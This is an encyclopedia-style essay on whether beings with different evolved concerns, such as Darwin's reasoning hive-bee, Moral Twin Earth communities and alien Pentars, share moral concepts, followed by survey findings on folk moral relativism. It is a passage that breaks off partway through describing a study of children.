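# Moral disagreement between agents with different evolved concerns

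## What it would take for two species to disagree about morality

Two speakers who condemn different things usually seem to contradict each other, but they do so only if they mean the same thing by words like "wrong". That is hard to tell when they belong to different species that evolved to care about different things. The problem belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, and partly to the philosophy of language.

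Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had grown to something like the human level, though it need not be a human conscience. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Among real bees, workers kill their brother drones and queens kill their daughter queens, and Darwin thought that natural selection had almost certainly produced this hatred of close kin because it served the hive. He compared the sense of right and wrong to the sense of beauty, which many animals may have even though they admire quite different objects.

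Darwin called the bee's sense a conscience because of how he thought a conscience works. In his account, hunger or the wish for revenge is strong for a while, then passes and is hard to recall, while the social instincts are always present. A creature with a good memory that has given in to a passing impulse will later compare the faded impulse with the social instinct it overrode, and will be dissatisfied with itself. Darwin called this feeling regret when it is weak and remorse when it is severe. He gave the example of a swallow that deserts her nestlings when the urge to migrate takes hold. If she had a human's memory, she would suffer agonies at the end of the journey, picturing them dead of cold and hunger. Language then lets the community tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens all of this. None of these steps depends on what the social instinct drives the creature to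 do, so a thinking bee would go through them all and end up with a duty to kill.

In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Darwin added a footnote answering two critics of his hive-bee example. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had remarked in *The Academy* in June 1872 that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, among other means. Frances Cobbe had complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty, and Darwin replied that the bee's instincts had arisen for the good of the community. Hallvard Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that the two replies are hard to reconcile. If serving the community is enough to justify what the bees do, Darwin has to approve of the infanticide as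 well, unless he can show that it did not serve the community.

The exchange proceeds as though the bee's "duty" were the same notion as the human one, but Darwin's own account of the word "ought" puts that in doubt. In the first edition he suggested that "ought" merely implies that a creature is conscious of a persistent instinct which guides it, and he thought it hardly a metaphor to say that hounds ought to hunt. If that is what the word means, a human who says that a brother ought to live is reporting one persistent instinct, a bee who says that he ought to die is reporting another, and both reports can be true. The disagreement that alarmed Cobbe would then disappear because of what "ought" means, without anyone changing their mind about the killing.

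### The human and the bee

Darwin's case needs to be more specific before it can serve as a test. Lillehammer observes that the passage does not separate circumstances outside the individual from circumstances within. The brother-killers Darwin describes could be ordinary people with a strange upbringing, or creatures born with different instincts. Ordinary people might change their views just by meeting kinder people, so the test should use creatures born with different instincts and treat them as a separate species.

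The human, an ordinary adult, says, "Killing a brother is wrong." The thought of doing it horrifies him, and if he had done it in a rage, he would feel guilty for the rest of his life. He tries to stop anyone who is about to do it, and he resents people who have done it and wants the law to punish them.

The bee belongs to a species that reasons and talks as well as humans do but has the concerns of a hive-bee. Her hive has more brothers than it can feed. A translator renders what she says as "Killing a brother is not wrong. It is a duty." She may be fond of one brother and let him go in a soft moment, but the memory torments her afterwards, as the memory of abandoning her young would torment Darwin's swallow. She blames sisters who let theirs go, advises the young ones to steel themselves, and kills when the time comes. She applies the word translated as "wrong" to sparing a surplus brother,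 hoarding food and deserting the hive. She says it in anger, and when another bee says it of something she is planning, she generally drops the plan.

The two agree that the brother wants to live, that the sting will hurt him, and that the stores will last longer once he is dead. If one of them is mistaken, it is not because she has missed a plain fact of this kind. The bee has thought about her morals about as hard as most humans think about theirs, and she has kept them. Sidgwick would presumably deny that she would still keep them after unlimited reflection. The example leaves this open, because on some accounts of meaning the answer affects what she is saying now.

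### Water, winter and bank

Philosophers call the thing or property that a word picks out its *reference*. The reference of "water" is a substance, H2O. "H2O" has the same reference, but plenty of people have thought about water all their lives without having heard of hydrogen. Sinan Dogramaci (2021) notes in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* that a person needs concepts of water, H2O and identity to believe that water is H2O. A *concept* in this sense is the component of a thought that a word expresses, and two speakers share one when their thoughts are about the same thing in the same way.

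*Content* is what a judgement or sentence says about the world, and it determines when the judgement or sentence is true. The word "winter" illustrates why content needs its own term. In July, a woman in Melbourne says on the telephone, "It is winter", and her cousin in Oslo says, "It is not winter." They use the word in the same sense, but she is talking about Melbourne and he is talking about Oslo, so both are right. "Bank" is a cruder case. It can mean the side of a river or a business that looks after money, but these meanings share a sound by coincidence and have no single concept behind them.

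A word means what it does because of facts about its speakers and their surroundings. "Water" might refer to H2O because people have mostly applied the word to H2O, because H2O caused them to start using it, because of what they would say if they learned more, or because of the part the word plays in their reasoning and actions. A *theory of content determination* (the field is also called metasemantics) is an account of which such facts give a word or thought its meaning. For "water", the candidates mostly support the same meaning, so there is little need to choose among them.

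Two species may not mean the same thing by their moral words. Dogramaci holds that moral terms have no definitions in more basic, non-moral terms. If he is right, a translator who has just met the bee cannot check the bee's word against a definition of "wrong". She has to work from what the bee says, does and feels, and from what is happening around it when it speaks. Philosophers call this radical interpretation.

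### Three readings of one exchange

In Dogramaci's test for what he calls disagreement in content, one party believes p, the other believes q, and p and q are not both true. "Are not" is best read as "cannot be", since otherwise anyone with a single false belief would disagree with everybody about everything. If the human thinks the brother weighs two grams and the bee thinks he weighs three, they pass the test.

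Whether two moral beliefs conflict depends on what the parties think, not on the words they use. Dogramaci uses subscripts to mark words that express different concepts. He sees no inconsistency if one person says that torture is wrong₁ and another denies only that it is wrong₂. That is right so long as the two concepts can apply to different acts. But "There is water in the glass" and "There is no H2O in the glass" use different concepts and still cannot both be true, because "water" and "H2O" pick out the same substance. The human and the bee would avoid contradicting each other if their moral words picked out different things.

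People can also be in conflict when their beliefs are compatible. Two colleagues agree that the office is at seventeen degrees, but one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. This is disagreement in attitude, in which the parties' aims, plans or approvals cannot all be satisfied, whether or not their beliefs conflict. Charles Stevenson and Allan Gibbard made it central to their accounts of moral talk. Two parties can disagree in this way without sharing a language, or even having one.

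A merely verbal dispute is an apparent conflict that disappears once it is clear that the parties are using a word in different senses. For example, one person might say that the bank is a lovely place for lunch, meaning the riverbank, while her friend says it is a dreadful one, meaning the bank that holds their money. Once they clear up which bank each of them meant, they can stop arguing without either changing her opinion.

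Suppose the human says that killing a brother is wrong, the bee says that it is not, and both use "wrong" to express the same concept. Then he believes that the killing has a certain property and she believes that it lacks that property, so they disagree in content and cannot both be right. One of them is mistaken about morality, however well informed both are about the hive.

The two disagree in attitude, whether or not her word means the same as his. He wants the brother to live and she wants the brother to die, so they cannot both get what they want.

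Suppose the bee's word for "wrong" refers to whatever damages the hive, while the human's refers to something else, perhaps what nobody may do to another person however much the group would gain. Killing a surplus brother doesn't damage the hive, so the bee is right, in her sense of the word, to deny that it is wrong. The human's claim that it is wrong can also be true in his sense. If the killing happens in a distant hive where the human has no wish to interfere, their aims don't conflict either, and the dispute is merely verbal. Once a translator explains the two words, they have nothing left to argue about.

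A recording of the conversation would not show which reading is correct. Both speakers shake their heads and say "You're mistaken", but so did the friends at the bank until somebody asked the question. Intuition is not a safe guide either. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who developed the Moral Twin Earth argument, find it obvious that speakers in roughly this position disagree, but Dogramaci has no firm intuition even about some human cases. He is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but not that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed over whether it was "permissible" to cut the heart out of a human sacrifice.

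### Does the bee's word mean "wrong"?

Moral realism is the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Dogramaci's example is that torturing a pig just for pleasure is wrong, and would remain wrong whatever people came to say or feel. Moral relativism is the view that a moral claim is true only relative to a moral code or set of attitudes, which is part of the claim's content. Similarly, "it is winter" is true only relative to a place, which speakers usually leave unstated. Dogramaci notes that "This is a reason for her to do that" appears to relate three things, a consideration, a person and an act. On the relativist's account, it also relates a fourth, a moral framework, even if the speaker doesn't realize it. The human's and the bee's claims are then each true relative to the speaker's own code, and their contents do not conflict.

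A realist can hold that the wrongness of killing a brother depends on nobody's attitudes and still doubt that the bee is talking about wrongness. Dogramaci is a realist of this kind. So a realist does not have to say that one of the two species is wrong about morality. Choosing between realism and relativism does not settle what the bee means, and we need a theory of content determination for that.

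Every such theory must therefore say whether the bee's word means "wrong". The example is designed to give the translator evidence for both answers. The bee uses the word to blame and to advise, feels guilt when it applies to her own acts, and lets it govern her choices, just as the human does with his word. This suggests that the two words share a meaning. But she withholds hers from an act that he counts among the worst there are, and applies it to the mercy that he would praise, which suggests that they do not. A theory has to settle which of these facts fixes the meaning, and give a reason that does not assume the answer about the bee.

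If the human and the bee disagree about whether she should kill her brother, at most one of them is right. Anyone who thinks it is the human must explain how his ancestors' evolution led to the truth when hers did not. Sharon Street demands such an explanation in her evolutionary argument against moral realism, and Dogramaci contends that her argument assumes the two disagree. If they don't, what the bee says about the killing may be true, and a human who wants to stop her will have to tell her something other than that she is mistaken.

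## Moral Twin Earth: the argument that different communities share moral meanings

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, made an argument about two human communities that would also give the human and the bee a shared meaning. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary landing on an island of cannibals. The islanders have a word "good" which, like the English one, is a general term of praise, but they use it of people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. The missionary uses it of people who are meek and gentle. The islanders understand that he is praising these people, and only his choice of people seems odd to them.

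Hare imagined a missionary among islanders who call people good for collecting scalps. He pointed out that if a word's meaning depended on what people apply it to, or on what causes them to apply it, "good" would mean, among other things, "doing no murder" when the missionary said it and "productive of maximum scalps" when the islanders did. The missionary could then call a scalp-collector bad, the islanders could call the same person good, and both could be right. Hare thought it plain that they disagree, and inferred that they mean the same thing by "good". Since they apply the word to such different people, he concluded that its meaning lies in the attitude it expresses. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, disown the story's stereotype of native peoples and reject Hare's step from real disagreement to shared meaning.

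Hare's argument threatens any account that ties the meaning of a moral word closely to how people apply it. By the 1980s, moral realists seemed to have a way to avoid this problem, because philosophers of language had explained how people can hold very different beliefs about a thing, apply a word for it differently, and still be talking about the same thing.

### Water on two planets

Hilary Putnam (1975) described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes, taps and bodies is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H2O but has a quite different microstructure. The people there call it "water". McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, imagines an Earthling who says "My glass is full of water" and a twin who replies "Your glass is not full of water". Their dispute is merely verbal, because one is talking about H2O and the other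 about XYZ. Both would describe water in the same way and apply the word to any clear, drinkable liquid they came across, but they mean different things by it because their communities have been dealing with different liquids.

Putnam held that "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff English speakers have been calling "water". He also held that the word designates that liquid *rigidly*, so English speakers use it to refer to H2O even when they describe an imaginary world in which something else fills the lakes.

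Richard Boyd extended this kind of account to moral words in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). On his theory, a term refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include workable ways of recognizing instances, the passing on of true beliefs, and deference to people who know more. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. None of this requires a definition, so Boyd thought people could talk about goodness while still finding out what it is.

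The theory allows for a great deal of moral error. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* cites Boyd's claim that Newtonians were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Likewise, people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings may have been talking about goodness but got it wrong because of self-interest or some other bias.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, draw two theses from Boyd's account. The *causal regulation thesis* is that, for each moral term, exactly one natural property regulates how humans use it. A natural property is one that belongs to the world science investigates. *Causal semantic naturalism* adds that the term rigidly designates this property. Boyd says little about which properties these might be, so Horgan and Timmons add a suggestion from David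 Brink, another realist. Brink proposes that moral properties are those that bear on the survival, needs and flourishing of humans, and leaves the details to whichever moral theory best fits all our beliefs.

### The argument in steps

Horgan and Timmons introduced Moral Twin Earth in papers from 1991 and 1992. It closely follows Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, with "good" and "right" in place of "water".

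1. Suppose that on Earth a consequentialist property regulates the word "good". People apply it to acts that produce the most happiness overall.
2. Moral Twin Earth is much like Earth, and its people have words that sound like "good" and "right". These words have the same practical role as ours, that is, the same place in blame, guilt, choice and advice. The twins use them to evaluate acts, people and institutions, and they usually act as their judgements direct.
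3. A different property regulates the twins' words. They apply "good" to acts that meet a deontological test, such as whether one could will that everybody act that way.
4. If causal semantic naturalism is true, the two communities' words designate different properties. They differ in meaning, just as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.
5. An Earthling who says that killing one innocent person to save many is "good" and a twin who says it is "not good" could then both be right.
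6. But it seems clear that the two disagree, and that visitors from Earth should translate the twins' words as "good" and "right".
7. So causal semantic naturalism is false.

Horgan and Timmons explain the difference between the two moralities by a difference in temperament. They suggest that people on Moral Twin Earth may feel guilt more readily and strongly than people on Earth, and sympathy less so. People who are quick to feel guilty might settle on strict prohibitions, while people who are quick to sympathize might judge acts by everyone's total happiness. The twins therefore differ from us in temperament as bees do, but to a much smaller degree. This difference matters to the argument because it explains the twins' moral views without supposing that they reason badly. As Väyrynen notes, Horgan and Timmons stipulate that both populations use the same reliable methods of moral inquiry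 equally well.

In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons tell a version of the story with Martians, a different species. They ask what each species would believe after ideal reflection, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they all fit together. Suppose that all humans would arrive at one consequentialist theory and all Martians at one deontological theory. (Horgan and Timmons don't believe that humans would all agree, but grant it for the sake of argument.) If the two species met, learned each other's languages and began to trade and mix, surely each would think the other had moral concepts, and they would argue about morality.

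Horgan and Timmons think something similar probably happens on Earth. Putnam described his disagreement with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Both were sophisticated philosophers who had thought hard about the question, and more thought seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, causal semantic naturalism implies that neither could translate the other's moral vocabulary.

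McPherson identifies three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that realists must explain what moral concepts refer to. The second is that moral concepts, unlike the concept of *now*, refer to the same thing regardless of who uses them or when, so a difference in reference implies a difference in concept. The third is that two people disagree about substance, rather than just words, only if they share a concept. David Merli and David Copp question the third, suggesting that Earthlings and their twins might mean different things by "good" and still disagree about what to do. Anyone who grants all three assumptions can adapt the argument for use against other theories of reference. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, therefore presents it as a threat to naturalist moral realism as a whole.

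### Relativism and chauvinism

Boyd and Brink wanted to defend objective moral truth, but Horgan and Timmons accuse them of unintentionally becoming relativists. Their theory, causal semantic naturalism, implies that the twins' moral words differ so much in meaning that neither group can translate the other's. Horgan and Timmons call this *conceptual relativism*. They distinguish it from the more usual *standard relativism*, which treats moral claims like "It is winter", a sentence whose truth depends on where and when it is said.

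Conceptual relativism is harmless for "water", since Earthlings and Putnam's twins are talking about different liquids. Horgan and Timmons call a relativist view *chauvinistic* when it denies a real disagreement between people. Such a view ties the meaning of a word too tightly to how one group uses it.

Horgan and Timmons first make this charge in the philosophy of mind. Suppose someone identifies belief with a state defined by a complete scientific psychology of humans. Martians whose psychology differed from ours in its finer details would then have no beliefs, even if all our common-sense claims about beliefs and desires were true of them. Horgan and Timmons think that Boyd and Brink make the same mistake about "good" when they tie its meaning to the moral theory that humans would reach.

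A realist could try to avoid chauvinism by relying only on platitudes to fix what moral words refer to. Two examples are that one ought not to do an act that is wrong, all things considered, and that right acts express equal concern and respect. The bee could accept the first without changing her mind about anything. Too many different properties fit the platitudes, so moral words would have no definite reference. Horgan and Timmons doubt that any naturalist realist can avoid both chauvinism and indeterminacy.

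They prefer to give up moral realism and explain moral words as mainly serving to guide action. On this account, to call an act wrong is to take a stand against it. Earthlings and twins mean the same thing because their moral words have the same function, and they disagree because they take opposite stands. The same is true of the missionary and the islanders. This explains the intuition but raises another difficulty. It is plainly valid to argue that lying is wrong, that if lying is wrong then getting your brother to lie is wrong, and hence that getting your brother to lie is wrong. Yet somebody who asserts only the second premise takes no stand against lying, so "lying is wrong" must contribute something else to that premise. McPherson observes that this difficulty, known as the Frege–Geach problem, still troubles people who hold non-descriptive views.

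The failure of Boyd's theory also does not show that "good" refers to nothing, because the word might refer to a property for some reason Boyd did not consider.

### Can anyone tell what the twins mean?

The Moral Twin Earth argument depends heavily on the intuition that the twins disagree with us. Dowell (2014) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that this intuition gives the argument no support. She begins by rewording the example. Saying that the twins use "the word 'right'" suggests that their word is the English one, with its English meaning, which is the point in question. So she calls their word "R". An English speaker then has to decide, from a description of how foreigners use "R", whether it means "right".

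Putnam asked his readers an easier question, whether XYZ is water, and "water" is a word they know how to use. Everyone who can use the word may implicitly grasp what makes a liquid water, but it would not follow that they could tell which words in an unknown language mean the same as "water". Dowell points out that ordinary English speakers can talk about elms without being able to say which similarities in use would make a word in an invented language mean "elm".

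Dowell finds further support in how children learn to speak. By the end of high school, the average child has learned sixty thousand words, many from a single encounter. Blind children learn as fast as sighted children, though they must be keeping track of things in different ways. Children pick up moral words early, and it is hard to believe that a child who can say "That's not right" has the skills of a field linguist. Dowell also thinks that meaning is a theoretical notion, which linguists use to explain how people communicate and coordinate. If so, the best theory determines whether "R" means "right", and untrained opinion is no better a guide to this than to whether two biological processes are of the same type.

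Dowell's argument is strong against a purely hypothetical case, but it has less force against the story in which humans and Martians live together. People who live together learn to translate, and a working practice of translation would surely be evidence about meaning. But nobody has such a practice with Martians, and imagining one only shows how we expect it to go. Her argument removes a reason that Hare, as well as Horgan and Timmons, had for thinking that the twins mean the same thing, but it doesn't show that they mean different things.

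Other critics of the intuition include Jorn Sonderholm, who tried to debunk it in 2013. Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who advise realists to accept that the speakers do not disagree. How widely people share the intuition is a separate question that requires surveys.

### Ways to keep the causal theory

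Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, accepts that the twins may well be talking about goodness, and thinks a causal theory can explain why. Two samples of water may have many things in common, such as being drinkable or having been collected in the morning. We ignore these similarities and use natural science to determine which kind of stuff "water" refers to. Sayre-McCord argues that we use the best moral theory, rather than any science, to determine which kind of thing "good" refers to.

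On this view, a moral word names a moral kind. Two communities mean the same thing by "good" if instances of the same moral kind regulate their use of the word, even if a scientist would see no similarity between the instances. Suppose people on one planet mostly encounter goodness as pleasure, and people on another mostly encounter it as satisfied preferences. If pleasure and satisfied preferences are both good, people on both planets are talking about goodness.

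Sayre-McCord suggests a way to test this. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself, and some hold that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. Anyone who believes this should say that twins whose use of "good" depends on something other than pleasure are not talking about goodness. He thinks people who can't accept that consequence also tend to reject hedonism. So our views about what the twins mean depend on our views about what is good.

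Sayre-McCord also describes a community that uses "justice" to guide its actions but applies the word only to whatever conforms to its existing social rules. Neither the rules nor the conduct is even approximately just. He says these people are talking about social approval, not justice. They still disagree with us about what should guide action, but he thinks this is best seen as a conflict in attitude. If he is right, two words can have the same practical role and still differ in meaning.

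The difficulty with this view is that we have to know what is good before we can tell who is talking about it. To find out whether the bee's word means "wrong", a translator would have to ask whether it responds to things that really are wrong, and the human and the bee would give her different answers. The view is still coherent, because the reference of a word might depend on moral facts that nobody has discovered yet, just as the reference of "water" once depended on undiscovered chemistry. But chemists could study water without first deciding whose word for it was correct, and the human and the bee have no comparable shared method for finding out what is wrong.

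Väyrynen instead replies that Boyd's theory never implied what Horgan and Timmons say it does. Boyd requires that our beliefs about goodness tend to become more accurate. Roughly, "good" refers to goodness only if at least some people are fairly good at finding out about it under ordinary circumstances. Väyrynen then considers what would happen if Earthlings and twins kept reasoning.

If the two communities' views would converge, the same property has very likely been regulating both words, and Boyd can agree that the communities disagree about it. If their views would stay apart even without bias or bad luck, then at most one community is on its way to the truth about goodness, if moral realism is true. Some difference between them must explain this. Either the word has a different practical role in each community, or one community began with much less accurate beliefs, or its methods are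 less reliable. Väyrynen argues that any of these differences makes it unclear whether both communities are talking about goodness, and the Moral Twin Earth argument depends on it being clear that they are.

One might object that both communities could get better at judging acts that pass both the consequentialist and the deontological test, while still disagreeing about other acts. Väyrynen answers that they would disagree about the shared cases too, because each community would say that such an act would not have been good if it had failed that community's own test.

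The difference in temperament is a problem for this reply. A people prone to guilt could start with different moral judgements from ours and then reason from them flawlessly. Väyrynen can say that their initial judgements were too inaccurate for their moral terms to refer to goodness. But one can also say that they were wrong about goodness from the start, which would mean they were talking about it. Choosing between these descriptions requires an intuition about what these people mean, and Väyrynen's reply gives no reason to abandon a firm intuition.

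### The astronaut who disagrees with nobody

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu changes the thought experiment so that no one has to judge whether two speakers disagree. An astronaut wakes up after a crash. She may have come from C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates people's moral concepts, or from D-Earth, where treating others as ends in themselves does. To help find out which, an alien nurse asks her whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. The astronaut is sure that it would be wrong. The nurse then learns that the spaceship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have damaged the astronaut's moral judgement. Sinhababu asks whether the astronaut should now conclude that pushing the man is right.

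Sinhababu thinks the natural answer is no. By contrast, if she had thought that water was H2O and then learned that the crash had scrambled her scientific beliefs and that XYZ regulated "water" in her community, she would accept that water is XYZ. Similarly, if she remembered her friend Ben as short but learned that a tall man regulated her use of "Ben", she would accept that Ben is tall. She can learn what water is and who Ben is from facts about causal regulation, but it seems she can't learn what is right from them. Utilitarians may be content with the verdict of C-Earth, so Sinhababu also describes K-Earth, where the regulating property makes "right" apply to killing strangers.

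In his other case, Grim Arc, a person considers whether racism would be right if race, class and gender had regulated the concept of rightness more strongly than anything else throughout history. Sinhababu says that if he turned out to be wrong about what regulates our words, he would start believing that water is XYZ, but he would not start believing in racism.

Dowell's objection does not apply here. The astronaut thinks about right and wrong in her own terms, just as Putnam's readers thought about water in theirs, so anyone who trusts the intuition about XYZ has little reason to distrust this one. Dowell is sympathetic to Ruth Millikan's theory that a word's meaning depends on the function that has kept people using it. Sinhababu raises the same problem for this theory, because the word "right" might have survived by helping to keep oppressive hierarchies in place.

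Boyd's defenders can reply, as Sayre-McCord notes, that a theory of reference can be true of a word even if competent speakers don't recognize it as true, so the astronaut might be wrong to resist what the nurse tells her. But it would be odd for speakers to accept so easily that causes determine what "water" refers to and so stubbornly refuse to accept the same about moral words. Sayre-McCord's own view explains this resistance better. The nurse has told the astronaut which natural property regulates the word, but the astronaut was wondering whether that property has any moral significance.

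Väyrynen's condition gives less protection. Boyd's formula requires beliefs to become approximately true of whatever property regulates the word. The people of K-Earth might meet this requirement by becoming very good at telling which acts kill strangers.

### What regulates the bee's word?

Horgan and Timmons state causal semantic naturalism only for human uses of moral words, but it is easy to extend to the bee. The acts she condemns all damage the hive. If damage to the hive regulates her word, and something else regulates the human's, then the two words designate different properties and both speakers may be right. Further reflection would make her a better judge of what damages the hive, but it wouldn't bring her and the human closer together.

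On this reading, the bee's and the human's claims do not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons would object that this is chauvinism, since the bee uses her word in blaming, feeling guilt and making choices, just as the human uses his. A realist who accepts the result still has a practical problem. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows the truths that each community expresses but still has to decide which truths to consult.

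We can be less confident of the intuition in the bee's case. Earthlings and twins call many of the same acts good and differ mainly over hard cases, whereas the bee sees a duty in something most humans would find monstrous. McPherson reports an objection from Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson that a planet strictly parallel to Putnam's would be radically alien. Philosophers disagree about how far we can trust intuitions about radically alien cases, and the bee is much more alien than the twins.

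The causal theory can also imply the opposite, depending on how we describe the property that regulates the bee's word. Damage to a hive is also damage to a community, and Darwin thought that human social instincts, like those of bees, had developed for the good of the community. If damage to the community regulates "wrong" in both species, then the two words have the same reference, the human and the bee disagree in content, and the bee is right about what she should do in her hive. The acts that each species has condemned over its history may fit both descriptions equally well. According to the causal regulation thesis, one property does the regulating, but the thesis gives us no way to tell whether that property is damage to a hive or damage to a community.

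Suppose, though, that the human learned from scientists that damage to the community had regulated his use of the word "wrong" all along. He already agrees that the stores will last longer once the brother is dead. If the causal theory is correct, he should conclude that killing the brother isn't wrong. Like the astronaut, he would probably refuse to draw that conclusion, and it is hard to see what he would have misunderstood about the word.

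## What people say when asked about distant cultures and aliens

Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that Earthlings and their twins contradict each other when one calls an act good and the other denies it. They relied on philosophers' reactions. Since 2004, researchers have asked students, online volunteers and children about similar disagreements, including some between a human and an alien.

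The first surveys seemed to support Horgan and Timmons. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) describes one in which Shaun Nichols told people that John thinks it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and that Fred thinks it is not. About 78 percent said that one of them was right and the other wrong. The rest answered that there is no fact of the matter. In a study by Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues, two girls disagreed about whether hitting and kicking are okay, and every child aged five or seven thought that only one of them could be right.

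Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people gave these answers because they were imagining a disagreement between people from the same culture. Similarly, Americans will probably say that two people who disagree about whether January is a winter month can't both be right, until they think of Australia. This explanation doesn't quite fit Nichols's survey, which states that John and Fred belong to different cultures (quoted in Beebe 2021, *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*). Mentioning this difference was apparently not enough to change most people's answers, and Sarkissian and colleagues went further by describing the other culture vividly.

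### Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars

In their first study, 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is morally wrong and somebody else thinks it is morally permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "at least one of them must be wrong".

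The researchers varied who the other person was. Some students read about Sam, an ordinary student at their own college who enjoys watching football. Others read about a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology from ours. Pentars have no interest in friendship or love, and their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

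Mean agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. On average, the students thought that a classmate and Sam could not both be right about Dylan, but leaned towards thinking that a classmate and a Pentar could. But the standard deviations were all above two points on a seven-point scale, so many students must have thought that either the classmate or the Pentar had to be wrong.

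American students might simply have learned that it is rude to condemn other cultures. To check this, Sarkissian and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 151 students at the National University of Singapore. The pattern was the same but much weaker. The other person's identity explained about 4 percent of the variation in answers, compared with 16 percent at Baruch.

Four more studies tested other explanations. When people see all the cases together, they tend to remove differences between their answers that they regard as bias. But 61 students at the College of Charleston who judged Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar side by side still answered differently, with means of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7.

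Another possibility was that students were thinking about where the act took place. The researchers described Horace and Dylan to 118 students as either American or Algerian. This made little difference, while the identity of the person judging them still mattered a great deal, so the students were not merely excusing people who act by the customs of their own country.

Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether some people think that nobody is ever wrong about anything. They asked 88 students at Duke University about a Mamilon who believes that pasta grows on trees, or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. Mean agreement that somebody must be wrong was 5.5 in these cases, but 3.3 when the Mamilon approved of robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or of breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital.

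The last study tested whether students had taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". Another 90 Duke students each answered one of two questions about a classmate and a Mamilon. Some rated whether at least one of the two beliefs must be incorrect, and the mean was 2.9 for moral beliefs and 4.7 for beliefs about pasta and Napoleon. Others rated whether at least one person must lack a good reason, and the mean was 4.4 for moral beliefs and 3.0 for the others. So the students distinguished truth from justification. Oddly, though, they were more willing to call a moral belief unreasonable than incorrect. Perhaps some wanted to condemn the Mamilon's view but were willing to criticize only his reasons.

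The main effect seems to be reliable. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which found the same effect.

### Disagreeing when nobody has to be wrong

A student might think that a classmate and a Pentar disagree, but also that both could be right. This matters to the Moral Twin Earth argument, because Horgan and Timmons infer from the disagreement that the two speakers mean the same thing. So Khoo and Knobe asked about disagreement and error separately in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018).

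The researchers recruited people online and told them that Sam, in conversation with a classmate, says, "Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong." Jim overhears him and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, Jim interrupts two members of an Amazonian tribe or two extraterrestrials. In the first experiment, 248 people rated either whether at least one of the judgements must be incorrect or whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". In the second, with 521 people, Jim left out the "No", and the researchers replaced the question about its appropriateness with one about whether the two speakers disagree. All ratings were again from 1 to 7.

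| Jim contradicts | First experiment: one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of the tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An alien | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The stranger the other speaker was, the less people thought that somebody had to be incorrect, but they still thought the two speakers disagreed. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the mean ratings for a moral dispute with a Pentar were 5.1 for how appropriate it was to say "No" and 3.7 for the claim that somebody must be incorrect. When Jim and the Pentar argued about Napoleon's helicopter, the means were 5.6 and 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

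Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language should allow for cases where two people disagree and neither says anything false. They suggest that Jim and the alien are making incompatible proposals about which norms to adopt.

Khoo and Knobe compared the moral dispute with a factual one, but not with a merely verbal one. If people would also say that the two friends who meant different banks disagree, the high ratings for Jim and the alien may show only that people call any exchange of this form a disagreement. Khoo and Knobe also studied disagreement as something people do in conversation, whereas the human and the bee might disagree without ever having met.

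### Max and Bontakon

*Children's developing metaethical judgments* (Schmidt, Gonzalez-Cabrera and Tomasello, 2017) looked for the same effect in 136 German children aged four, six and nine. Each child sat with two puppets and watched short films. In one film a character said it was going to tear up another's drawing, and in another a character said it was going to pull somebody's hair. Each film stopped before the character acted, and the puppets gave their opinions. Max, who came from the child's own area, said the act was wrong, and the other puppet said it was okay.

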